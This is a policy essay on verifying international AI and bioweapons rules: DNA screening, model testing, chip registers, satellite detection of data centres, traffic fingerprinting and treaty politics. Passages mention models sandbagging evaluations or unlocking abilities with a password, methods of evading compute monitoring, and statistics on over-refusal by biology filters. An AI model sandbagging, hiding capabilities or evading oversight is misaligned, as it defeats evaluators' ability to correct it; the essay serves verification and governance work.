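Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the Biological Weapons Convention has no independent body to check whether states comply. The Soviet Union joined it and then built an enormous secret weapons programme. A state that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the Security Council, but the accused or its ally may hold a veto there.

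Governments tried to fix this between 1995 and 2001 by negotiating a protocol. States would declare relevant laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would visit these sites and investigate suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its biological defence work.

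The first of these objections is hard to answer because much of the equipment has ordinary uses, so an inspector who finds a fermentation tank learns very little about what its owner intends. Lewis recalls that early planners even considered restrictions on breweries, whose equipment can also produce biological weapons.

At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump promised that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but he did not explain how it would work. AI could plausibly compare scientific papers, trade records and satellite images to pick out sites that deserve a closer look. Somebody would then have to visit those sites, and the convention still gives nobody the right to do so. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*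 (2026), a detailed account of the latest talks, does not mention the American system.

Those talks take place in a working group that the member states created in 2022. Its seven topics include scientific developments and cooperation, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Its task includes developing "possible legally-binding measures" (UN, 2026). The group was meant to finish sooner, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the December 2025 session could not complete a final report. The next session, in February 2026, made "modest progress", according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

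The August session went better. Iran and the United States both asked for more time on one proposal, but by the afternoon everybody had accepted a new version. By the end of the session, 93.5% of the draft text was in green, which marks agreed wording, or in yellow. That percentage overstates the result, because the paragraphs on verification mostly list what future discussions might cover. A state can accept them all and still refuse every inspection. The draft would also set up two permanent mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation.

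The UN's *Session Program* (2026) lists the group's tenth session for 7–11 December, the last before its mandate expires. CBW Events reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The next review conference is in 2027. Some delegates already wonder whether to move part of the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons.

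States also disagree about what should happen after a suspected attack. The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged uses of chemical and biological weapons under procedures that the General Assembly approved in 1990. Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked for a review of those procedures in October 2026, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The procedures would benefit from updating, but a review would also give governments that oppose investigations a chance to weaken them.

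Still, a rule against bioterrorism could avoid much of what made the 2001 protocol fail. The protocol was meant to uncover weapons programmes that governments were hiding. Under a duty to regulate DNA companies and AI developers, governments would instead be trying to stop private attackers, which they mostly want to do anyway. Other states could begin checking compliance by reading the national law and asking how often the regulator applies it, without entering military laboratories.

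### Five kinds of rule, and where they already bind

| Rule | Where it is binding | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Every UN member must have one under Resolution 1540; US law allows life imprisonment | Complete laws in every country, and the means to enforce them |
| Tests and safeguards for general AI models | The EU, for the most capable models; California, in a narrower form | A duty that covers developers everywhere |
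| Controlled access to biological design tools | No treaty requires it | Criteria for which tools to restrict and who may use them |
| Screening of DNA orders and customers | No treaty requires it; national rules are patchy | A duty on every supplier |
| Outbreak detection | Nearly all states, under the International Health Regulations | Laboratories and staff in poorer countries |

The EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including help with biological weapons, since August 2025. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with such weapons. Elsewhere, safeguards are mostly voluntary.

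AI companies can quickly change what their models block. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, because it had been blocking too many harmless ones. The model still refuses work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Despite his alarm, Gates also thought Anthropic's filters were too strict, and complained that people asking about cancer ended up with a weaker model.

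Because plotters are so rare, a filter can block far more honest users than plotters. Suppose one biology user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and a filter stops 95% of plotters but also 1% of other users. It would turn away about 1,000 honest users for each plotter. Cutting the wrongful blocks by 85% would leave 150, which is much better if the filter still catches the plotter. A treaty that only demanded "strong safeguards" would give companies no guidance on this trade-off, and any refusal rate fixed in the treaty would soon be wrong.

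Controlled access is one solution. Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms, and the one for general use has extra biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a Life Sciences Verification Program, to which organisations can apply if the safeguards hinder their biological research. This lets an American company decide which of the world's biologists are legitimate. A university in Nairobi that it turned down would have no obvious place to appeal.

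Biological design tools, which are specialised models that propose proteins or genetic sequences, need separate rules. University groups often build them with far less computing power than a general model takes, so compute thresholds would miss most of them. Restricting all of them would hamper drug research, so a rule should cover only the few whose abilities could help someone make weapons. Gates suggests that open-source models could remain free if they ran on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still in place, though an open-weight model can run anywhere.

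He also argues that kill switches alone would not prevent an attack, because the authorities need records of what people do with the models. He is right, since a plotter may want only a few answers over several months and get them before anyone thinks of a shutdown. The logs that a convention would require for agents would help here too. They would also contain the private questions of millions of patients and scientists, so investigators should need a court's permission to search them.

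### Checking who buys DNA

Screening is probably the most useful of the five rules, because it applies at the point where a plan has to become something physical. A company that makes DNA to order compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, so they bear a cost that competitors who don't screen avoid.

Governments have been slow to require screening. A 2024 US framework told institutions with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law.

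AI makes screening more valuable but also harder. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software makers then updated their products, which caught most of the redesigned versions but not all. A treaty that fixed a list of sequences would therefore become outdated. The other half of the rule, checking customers, would stay useful for longer, because an unfamiliar buyer with no laboratory address looks suspicious whatever they order.

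Detecting outbreaks helps when prevention has failed, whether the cause is a terrorist, an accident or nature. Governments must already notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international health emergency. An AI convention has little to add here, except perhaps a duty for developers to warn health authorities when they discover a credible plot.

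### A possible article, and how to define "substantial"

An article on biological misuse could combine these duties:

> 1. Each Party shall make it a crime to develop, acquire or use a biological weapon with the help of an AI system, to attempt to do so, or to knowingly supply an AI system or genetic material for that purpose.
> 2. Before a developer releases a model that meets the criteria in the technical annex, including a biological design tool, an independent evaluator shall test how much the model could help someone make such a weapon, with and without its safeguards.
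> 3. Unless the tests rule out substantial help, the developer shall offer the relevant functions only to verified users with a peaceful purpose, keep records of their use for two years, and report any suspected plot to a national authority at once.
> 4. Each Party shall require sellers of synthetic DNA or RNA, and of machines that make it, to check each order and customer, refuse suspicious orders and report them.
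> 5. A panel of scientists shall revise the annex every six months and keep confidential any detail that could help an attacker.
> 6. Researchers from every Party may apply for access under the same criteria. Whoever refuses an application shall give reasons, and an independent body shall hear appeals.

Paragraph 1 repeats existing law, except that it removes any doubt about people who knowingly supply a model. The hardest question is how to define "substantial" in paragraph 3. The interval in Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate reaches 2.62, so the models of mid-2025 would have faced restrictions if "substantial" meant doubling a beginner's chance of success, but not if it meant tripling it. Scientists can measure, at least roughly, how much a model raises that chance, but governments would have to decide how large an increase to accept.

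The paragraph places the burden on the developer because proof of danger would come too late. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, when the models they had tested were no longer the best available. Evaluators would have to rely mainly on faster tests, and use occasional large trials to check how well these predict what people can do in a laboratory.

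Developers can fairly object that no test can completely rule out a model helping with bioterrorism, so evaluators might restrict every capable model to be safe. The six-monthly review and the right of appeal would limit the damage. Restricting only "the relevant functions" would also help, because the same model could still answer a student's homework question about cells.

### Under the old convention or a new one

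Governments could put these duties into an AI convention or attach them to the existing Biological Weapons Convention. The easiest step would be a formal understanding at the 2027 review conference that the duty to "prohibit and prevent" in Article IV includes regulating AI models and DNA suppliers. The 1996 review conference did something similar when it affirmed that the convention bans the use of biological weapons, even though Article I does not mention use. Parliaments would not need to ratify such an understanding, but its wording would need consensus and so would probably be vague. A government that ignored it would face little more than criticism.

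A protocol could include the whole article, and it would bind the states that ratified it. It would draw on officials who have worked on biological weapons for decades. But they have failed to agree for most of that time, and a proposal for binding rules would revive the dispute over inspections. The convention already faces a "defining test", according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Its staff and procedures also have little to do with AI developers. The annual meetings agreed in 2022 run only until 2026, as UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) shows, so a new negotiation would need a new decision.

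An AI convention would have the right regulators, because the authority that inspects a developer's logs and shutdown drills could check its biological tests at the same time. But states that agree about bioterrorism might spend years arguing about shutdown orders before anything took effect. If the convention were a framework, governments could open the biological article for signature first, as a separate protocol.

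The Security Council could act faster than any of these. A successor to Resolution 1540 that named DNA suppliers and AI developers would bind every UN member as soon as the Council adopted it, without ratification. It would need votes from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. When the Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, some governments objected that a few states were making law for all the others, and the countries with the fewest resources to enforce a new resolution would object again.

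It would probably be best to settle DNA screening and model testing separately. DNA screening could go through a Council resolution or the 2027 conference, because it concerns a small industry and its value does not depend on forecasts about AI. Model testing belongs in an AI convention, whose annex can be updated as the technology changes.

Either way, poorer countries will ask what they get in return. Article X of the 1972 convention promises the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and some governments regard export controls as a breach of that promise. Delegates were still arguing over transfer restrictions on the last day of the August session, and left one sub-paragraph open. If a foreign supplier refuses a biologist's order because it has never heard of her university, she will see screening as one more such restriction. Paragraph 6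 would give her the reasons for the refusal and a way to appeal, but a fund that helped laboratories like hers get verified would probably win more votes.

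## Could anyone verify that states and companies comply?

A government that joined a convention could already see from outside that its rivals had large data centres, and inspectors could count the chips inside and watch the operators switch them off. But nobody can yet reliably check what a rival's chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. How hard a violation is to catch depends largely on how much computing it needs.

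### A training run and an agent's task

Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This is 40% of the speed in the earlier examples, because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. A site with 10,000 of these chips performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reaches 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 29 days. The chips would cost roughly $310 million at 2025 prices, and the site would draw about 10 megawatts continuously.

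An agent's task takes far less computation than a training run. A model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token needs about two operations per parameter, or 10^11 FLOP per token. An agent that uses a million tokens on a long task needs about 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the training run. One chip could do that in about four minutes. In the 29 days it takes to train one model, the site could instead run a hundred million such tasks, and it would look much the same from outside.

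### Counting chips from the factory

Under a chip register, the factory would give each AI chip an ID, and every owner would report when they sold, moved or scrapped it. Inspectors would then compare the totals. If factories had made a million chips, declared sites held 930,000 and owners had scrapped 20,000, somebody would have to explain where the other 50,000 were.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this would work for new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. A secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today. Barten also co-wrote the conditional treaty described earlier, so he has a reason to be optimistic, but the paper also describes where verification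 fails.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only about 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for. These probably have many owners, but if one government had all of them, it could perform 10^25 FLOP in seven hours.

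A server could also help to verify a chip's location by sending a request that only that chip can respond to and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip had not moved to Shenzhen, which is farther away than that. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this method as nearly ready and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million over several years.

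Analysts can already track chips through customs data, but governments would still have to build a full register. The register would show them who is buying computing power, information that companies consider a trade secret. If it included locations, it would also give an enemy a list of targets.

### Looking for hidden sites

Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres, but it has cooling towers usually found on much larger buildings. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones in the sample. The table combines the chip speed assumed above with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what an observer would see.

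| Chips at the site | Power | What an observer could see | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant, difficult to hide | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on an oddly small building | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket | 9½ months | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 9½ months |

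A stricter cap on training is harder to verify. To exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP within a month, a developer would need a site that satellites normally find. Exceeding MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes only 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss.

These figures assume nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, for example, that a government could hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips inside a working factory. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

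Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw nearly constant power, while most offices use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States has at least 137 of them, some as large as 500 megawatts. A state would also have to let foreigners see its utilities' records, whereas satellite monitoring needs no permission and reveals little that rivals don't already photograph.

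A state or company could also cheat by dividing a training run among many small sites connected by the internet. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way. He also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who says that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over nearly all computers. This is a much better objection to rules on small models than to rules on the largest ones, for which it is probably too pessimistic because nobody has shown that scattered sites can train frontier models.

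### What inspectors and devices can learn inside

Inspectors who visit a data centre can compare serial numbers with the register, follow the cables to see which chips work together, and check that idle chips are really off. These checks need a lot of people but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that such access can often make up for technical tools that do not exist yet.

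An inspector standing next to a rack cannot see whether it is training a model or answering customers. Software can make a good guess from power use and network traffic, and it has recognised training with 95% accuracy in tests where the operators were not trying to fool it. Visits also put secrets at risk, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable disk.

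Several research groups therefore want devices to report how chips are used. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, describe three kinds: security features inside the chip, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. They could work together roughly as follows:

1. A tap records the traffic between the chips and sends the other party a digital fingerprint of it, like the one for agents' logs. The fingerprint does not reveal the data.
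2. The operator declares which jobs the chips ran.
3. The inspectors pick a few minutes at random, and the operator hands over the program and data for those minutes to a computer that both sides trust.
4. That computer repeats the work. If the result matches the fingerprint, the declaration was true for those minutes.
5. Power readings show roughly how much computing the whole site did, so the inspectors can check that the declared jobs add up.

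Suppose the readings imply that the site performed 10^25 FLOP in a month, but the declared jobs account for only 7 × 10^24. The missing 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train another DeepSeek-V3.

Random checks can also catch a large run that someone has divided into small jobs, provided the inspectors can recognise one of those jobs. If the run is divided into 1,000 jobs and inspectors check 1% of all jobs, they have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing all of them. If it is divided into only 58, a number that Ansari takes from a RAND study, they would miss them all 56% of the time, and would have to check 5% of all jobs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. A 1% check would miss a single forbidden agent task 99% of the time.

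These devices are mostly still designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic plan for a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic. That is an early stage for a device that has to withstand a hostile government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

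### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Even a perfect record of a training run does not show whether the resulting model is dangerous, so an independent evaluator, a body outside the developer, has to test the model or inspect its safeguards. The evaluator first has to confirm that it has the right model, since a developer could submit a weaker model than the one it releases. A fingerprint of the weights would help the evaluator check that the model it tested is the one in use.

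The tests themselves are less reliable. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A model may also perform badly on purpose, and Harack and colleagues mention models that show an ability only after someone enters a password.

Evaluation also risks exposing secrets on both sides. The developer has to give the evaluator some access to its model, and the evaluator has to protect test questions that might help someone make a weapon.

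An evaluator that depends on the developer for fees and access has a reason to be lenient. A convention could instead have governments fund evaluations through a levy on developers and assign the evaluators. Other states might still suspect a national institute of protecting its own country's companies, so evaluators from those states should be able to repeat a sample of the tests.

Whistleblowers can report things that no sensor would pick up, such as a hidden site, a false log or an order to cheat on a test. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 200 people know about a forbidden training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only ten people know, the chance is less than 10%. The 1% figure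 may be a large overestimate in a country that imprisons informants.

A convention could require states to protect employees from being fired or prosecuted for reporting a suspected violation to the treaty body. Baker and colleagues recommend narrow, confidential reports, which would let an engineer disclose a secret training run without publishing the company's code. Someone who reports on their own government will probably also need asylum, which the other parties could promise in advance.

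### Easy and hard things to prove

Proving that something exists is much easier than proving that it does not, as Harack and colleagues point out. This favours a rule on shutdown, because a government can demonstrate that it is able to stop a training run. It can invite foreign observers to choose the time, and a meter outside the building will show the power falling. Such a drill tests the capacity the treaty requires, though it can't show that no copy of the model is running elsewhere.

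Verifying a cap on training requires proving that no forbidden run has taken place anywhere. Inspectors cannot search every building, but the more chips they account for, the fewer are left for a secret run. This works reasonably well as long as a violation requires thousands of chips running for weeks.

Inspectors would need a different kind of evidence to check compliance with rules on agents, because the same computation can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. An agent probing a bank's network, for example, may be working for the bank or for a thief. An inspector would need the operator's logs, the list of permissions and sometimes the customer's contract. Harack and colleagues call the verification of agents that use outside tools "underexplored". States could still check one another's regulators, for instance by asking to see the records of 50 inspections and repeating five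 of them.

Biological misuse is the hardest kind to detect by monitoring computing. The small training run described earlier, which might strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, would take about 22 minutes on a server with eight chips, and asking the model for advice takes far less computing. Inspectors could not use a chip register or satellites to tell either from ordinary work, so verification has to concentrate on the companies that a plotter would use. An inspector could check that a developer's model refuses a set of dangerous requests, or order harmless DNA that a screening system should flag and see whether the seller questions the order.

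### Nuclear and chemical inspections

Proposals for verifying AI rules often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States declare what they have, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and uses that amount to decide what inspections must detect. AI chips are also expensive and countable, and they come from few suppliers, so a chip register could serve the same purpose as the agency's records of nuclear material.

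The comparison with nuclear inspections fails in several ways. Border detectors can pick up radioactive material, but AI chips look like ordinary electronics. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors may find long afterwards, whereas a properly wiped computer retains almost no evidence of what it ran. Reactor fuel needs further enrichment before anyone can use it in a weapon, but a chip used for weather forecasting can train a forbidden model without any physical change. If inspectors seize the chips after training, copies of the model may already be in other countries.

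A register limited to declared AI chips would have the same weakness as nuclear inspections in Iraq before 1991. The IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked on a secret weapons programme. States later agreed on an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers an industry that, like AI, is mostly civilian. It sorts chemicals into lists by risk. Companies report what they make to their governments, which pass the reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and OPCW inspectors visit the companies' plants. Ansari notes that other researchers see the convention's controls on precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, as a good model for controlling chips.

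Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. The host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive at the point of entry before letting them into the site. Traces of a nerve agent might well survive that delay, but an operator could delete a model in minutes. An AI treaty would need much faster access, or devices that were already recording before the inspection was demanded.

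The IAEA also depends on the consent of the states it inspects, and it cannot shut down their reactors remotely. Some proposals would let an outside authority disable AI chips. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this, because it would give the few countries that produce them a great deal of power.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

Governments have sometimes refused inspections because of what else the inspectors might learn. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his security services protected him. Fear of exposing commercial and military secrets also contributed to the failure of the biological weapons protocol in 2001. With AI, the worry would be that inspections could lead to the theft of models or reveal the location of chips that armed forces rely on.

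OPCW inspectors can set their analysis equipment to report only chemicals on the treaty's lists, so they do not learn what else a company makes. Harack and colleagues propose a similar approach for computing. The two sides would build a neutral data centre together and guard it jointly. One side would bring its model and training records, the other would bring its secret tests, and both would review the software. Only the finding on whether the model complied would leave the building.

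This relies on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Some leading chips already offer this, but Ansari reports that it did not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, as all large training runs are, and its designers did not build it to resist an owner who takes the hardware apart. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, is a more elegant method, but it needs far too much computing for models of this size.

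People could make some of the judgements instead. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments read their source code in tightly controlled rooms. An assessor in the neutral data centre could examine suspicious material and send out only a yes or a no. But assessors would remember what they saw, so Harack and colleagues consider restrictions ranging from a ban on working for AI companies to living in an isolated place for years. Such restrictions may make it hard to recruit good engineers.

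Each side also has to trust the equipment. China would have reason to suspect a monitoring feature inside an American chip, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate monitoring devices are easier to trust because they can use older technology and both sides can supervise the factory. Baker and colleagues add that the monitoring system could concentrate information and power, so they would limit it to sites that use thousands of chips for months.

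Military computing will probably be the hardest to include. Harack and colleagues suggest putting chips in sealed shipping containers, which both sides would inspect before the owner hid them at a secret location. Each container would keep transmitting evidence that nobody had opened it. They call the idea speculative and admit that an adversary might find a container by setting off a small earthquake and noting when its sensors reacted. A state could also hand over digital fingerprints of its data immediately and the data itself months later, when it was less sensitive, but a violation could continue during those months. If the treaty exempted military sites, a government could move a forbidden training run into one.

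### How much certainty, and how soon

No arms control treaty has ever offered complete certainty that its parties comply. Harack and colleagues recall that when the US Senate was considering the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Secretary of State George Shultz testified that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He thought the treaty's overlapping checks were good enough. Parties need to believe that they would discover a serious violation in time to respond, and their ability to do so also affects whether other parties are tempted to cheat.

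How much monitoring is enough depends on what is being regulated. Suppose inspectors can fully monitor 80% of a country's million AI chips. The other 200,000 could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 35 hours, so the monitoring would be nearly useless against a government determined to break a cap on training. The same coverage would be quite useful for supervising agents, because most accidents come from carelessness, and careless operators don't deliberately move to unmonitored chips, though plotters might.

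Researchers disagree about how long the missing tools would take to build and install. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop new monitoring features, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. He puts the total at six to eight years or more, which means 2032 at the earliest if work started now. He also worries that chip production could spread to more countries between 2032 and 2036, making it harder for governments to require these features. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful because they rely more on external devices, which they think could take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install. That seems optimistic, because rival intelligence services would try to defeat the devices.

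Until such tools exist, a treaty would have to depend on chip records, satellites, drills, whistleblowers and a large number of inspectors with broad access. Governments that object to foreign inspectors may prefer to wait for the devices, but training would become easier to hide in the meantime. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train in a month today would take about 14 chips in six years. The devices would still help inspectors check the largest training runs of 2032, but anyone could match a model from 2026 using a single room of equipment that satellites could not detect.

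## Would the United States, China and other governments agree?

Most governments would probably agree to negotiate on AI safety, but the United States and China, which have the largest AI developers, have so far agreed only to talk to each other. President Trump rejects global regulation. China wants the United Nations to lead, but it has shown little interest in slowing its own developers. Both governments worry about runaway agents and about terrorists getting biological weapons, so a narrow agreement on those subjects has a better chance than a general convention.

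### Trump's objection to global rules

In his September 2026 speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to regulate AI, El Cronista reports. He also announced that US government documents would start calling AI "superintelligence", or SI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI.

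Trump acknowledges that AI has dangers. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". His government has agreed to discuss AI risks with China, and in 2025 he promised to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. His objection seems to be mostly about who oversees AI, so he would probably accept a treaty that left enforcement to national governments more readily than one that sent UN inspectors into American data centres.

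Even a president who wanted a treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators could block it if all 100 voted. Some members of Congress want strict rules. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But the House has no vote on ratifying treaties, and the United States will join only a treaty that Trump wants until his term ends in January 2029.

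### What China supports

China's foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in a fairer system of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. President Xi Jinping told Trump on 19 November that their countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* describes a joint statement with the Netherlands in which China also endorsed a UN role in governing military AI.

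None of this commits China to a limit. Lewis thinks that China believes it can manage the risks without pausing development, and he warns that it might join negotiations to slow the United States down. He says that in talks on conventional weapons, China carefully proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. China could use the same tactic with a cap on training compute. If the largest American training run had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the largest Chinese one 10^26, a cap of 2 × 10^26 would immediately block American runs of that size but let China double its largest. The United States would be just as tempted to propose a cap that froze its lead.

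The dispute over chips makes such bargaining harder. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting computing power in third countries. On 4 December, China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). China has proposed its own export controls on AI tools that were trained with sensitive data and can be used for hacking.

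China would have little reason to accept international monitoring of its chips while the United States was trying to stop it from buying more. It would probably ask for easier access to chips in return, but the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says American laboratories must keep their advantage. US export controls are also changing what inspectors would have to monitor. Anews reports that Alibaba is training its next model on chips it designed itself, and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. A chip register would then depend more on Chinese manufacturers' records.

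### Europe, Singapore and Russia

The most ambitious requests have come mainly from leaders of middle powers. On 21 September Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 22 leaders signed, according to Biometric Update. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore and the president of the European Commission, but not Trump or Xi. They want developers to test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to check them. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

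European governments would give up less than the United States by signing such a treaty. EU law already requires developers of the most capable models to assess their risks, so a treaty would mainly extend similar duties to companies elsewhere. But European governments do not always follow Washington on hardware. The Dutch foreign minister opposes a US bill that would further restrict exports of chip-making machines to China, and says the Netherlands decides its own export controls. Dutch cooperation would matter a lot to a chip register because ASML, which makes these machines, is Dutch.

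On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the General Assembly for a treaty, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He suggested modelling its technical standard-setting on the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, and its verification on the IAEA. He would start with comparable tests and reports of cross-border incidents, because countries do not trust one another enough for more. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration by the network Parliamentarians for Global Action, asking the Assembly to open negotiations. They cannot commit their governments, but some might eventually vote on ratification.

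Russia's position is less clear. It wrote the resolution on non-military AI that an Assembly committee approved in November, yet activists accuse it of blocking stronger rules on autonomous weapons. These positions are consistent if Russia wants a say in how others govern AI but no limits on its own armed forces. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). So the three can still reach agreements about danger, at least on nuclear risks, where their countries have decades of experience.

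### The fear of being left out

Many poorer countries worry more immediately that they will not get to use AI at all. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, told Goldberg that some developing countries suspected the emphasis on safety was a way to deny them access. They wondered whether it would lead to another Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and asks all the others not to have them. Dwan now sees more agreement that safety needs to be discussed.

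A compute cap could easily revive the suspicion. Renting the 1,000 chips that could break MIRI's cap in a month would cost about $1.4 million, at $2 an hour per chip. Even Barbados could afford that, but the cap would forbid it. Barbados would still have to rent its most capable AI from American or Chinese companies, and the treaty might stop anyone else from building a competitor. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the Bridgetown summit that small states often had no say in rules that affected them, and that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

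Safety can also mean something different in these countries. According to a UN scientific panel's brief, reported by allAfrica (2026), models perform worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A health ministry there may care more about a chatbot that gives bad advice in the local language than about a model that escapes from a laboratory in California.

Rich governments would probably have to pay to win these countries over. Participants in Bridgetown proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to build up countries' AI skills and equipment. Berliner Zeitung notes that the summit's declaration names no donors.

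### Which companies want binding rules

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council in September that no company or state could manage the risks alone, and both supported international safeguards. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. According to VOA, the essay asks AI researchers to leave the "default path", which is different from asking governments for a treaty. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but also needed to spread faster, especially in poorer countries.

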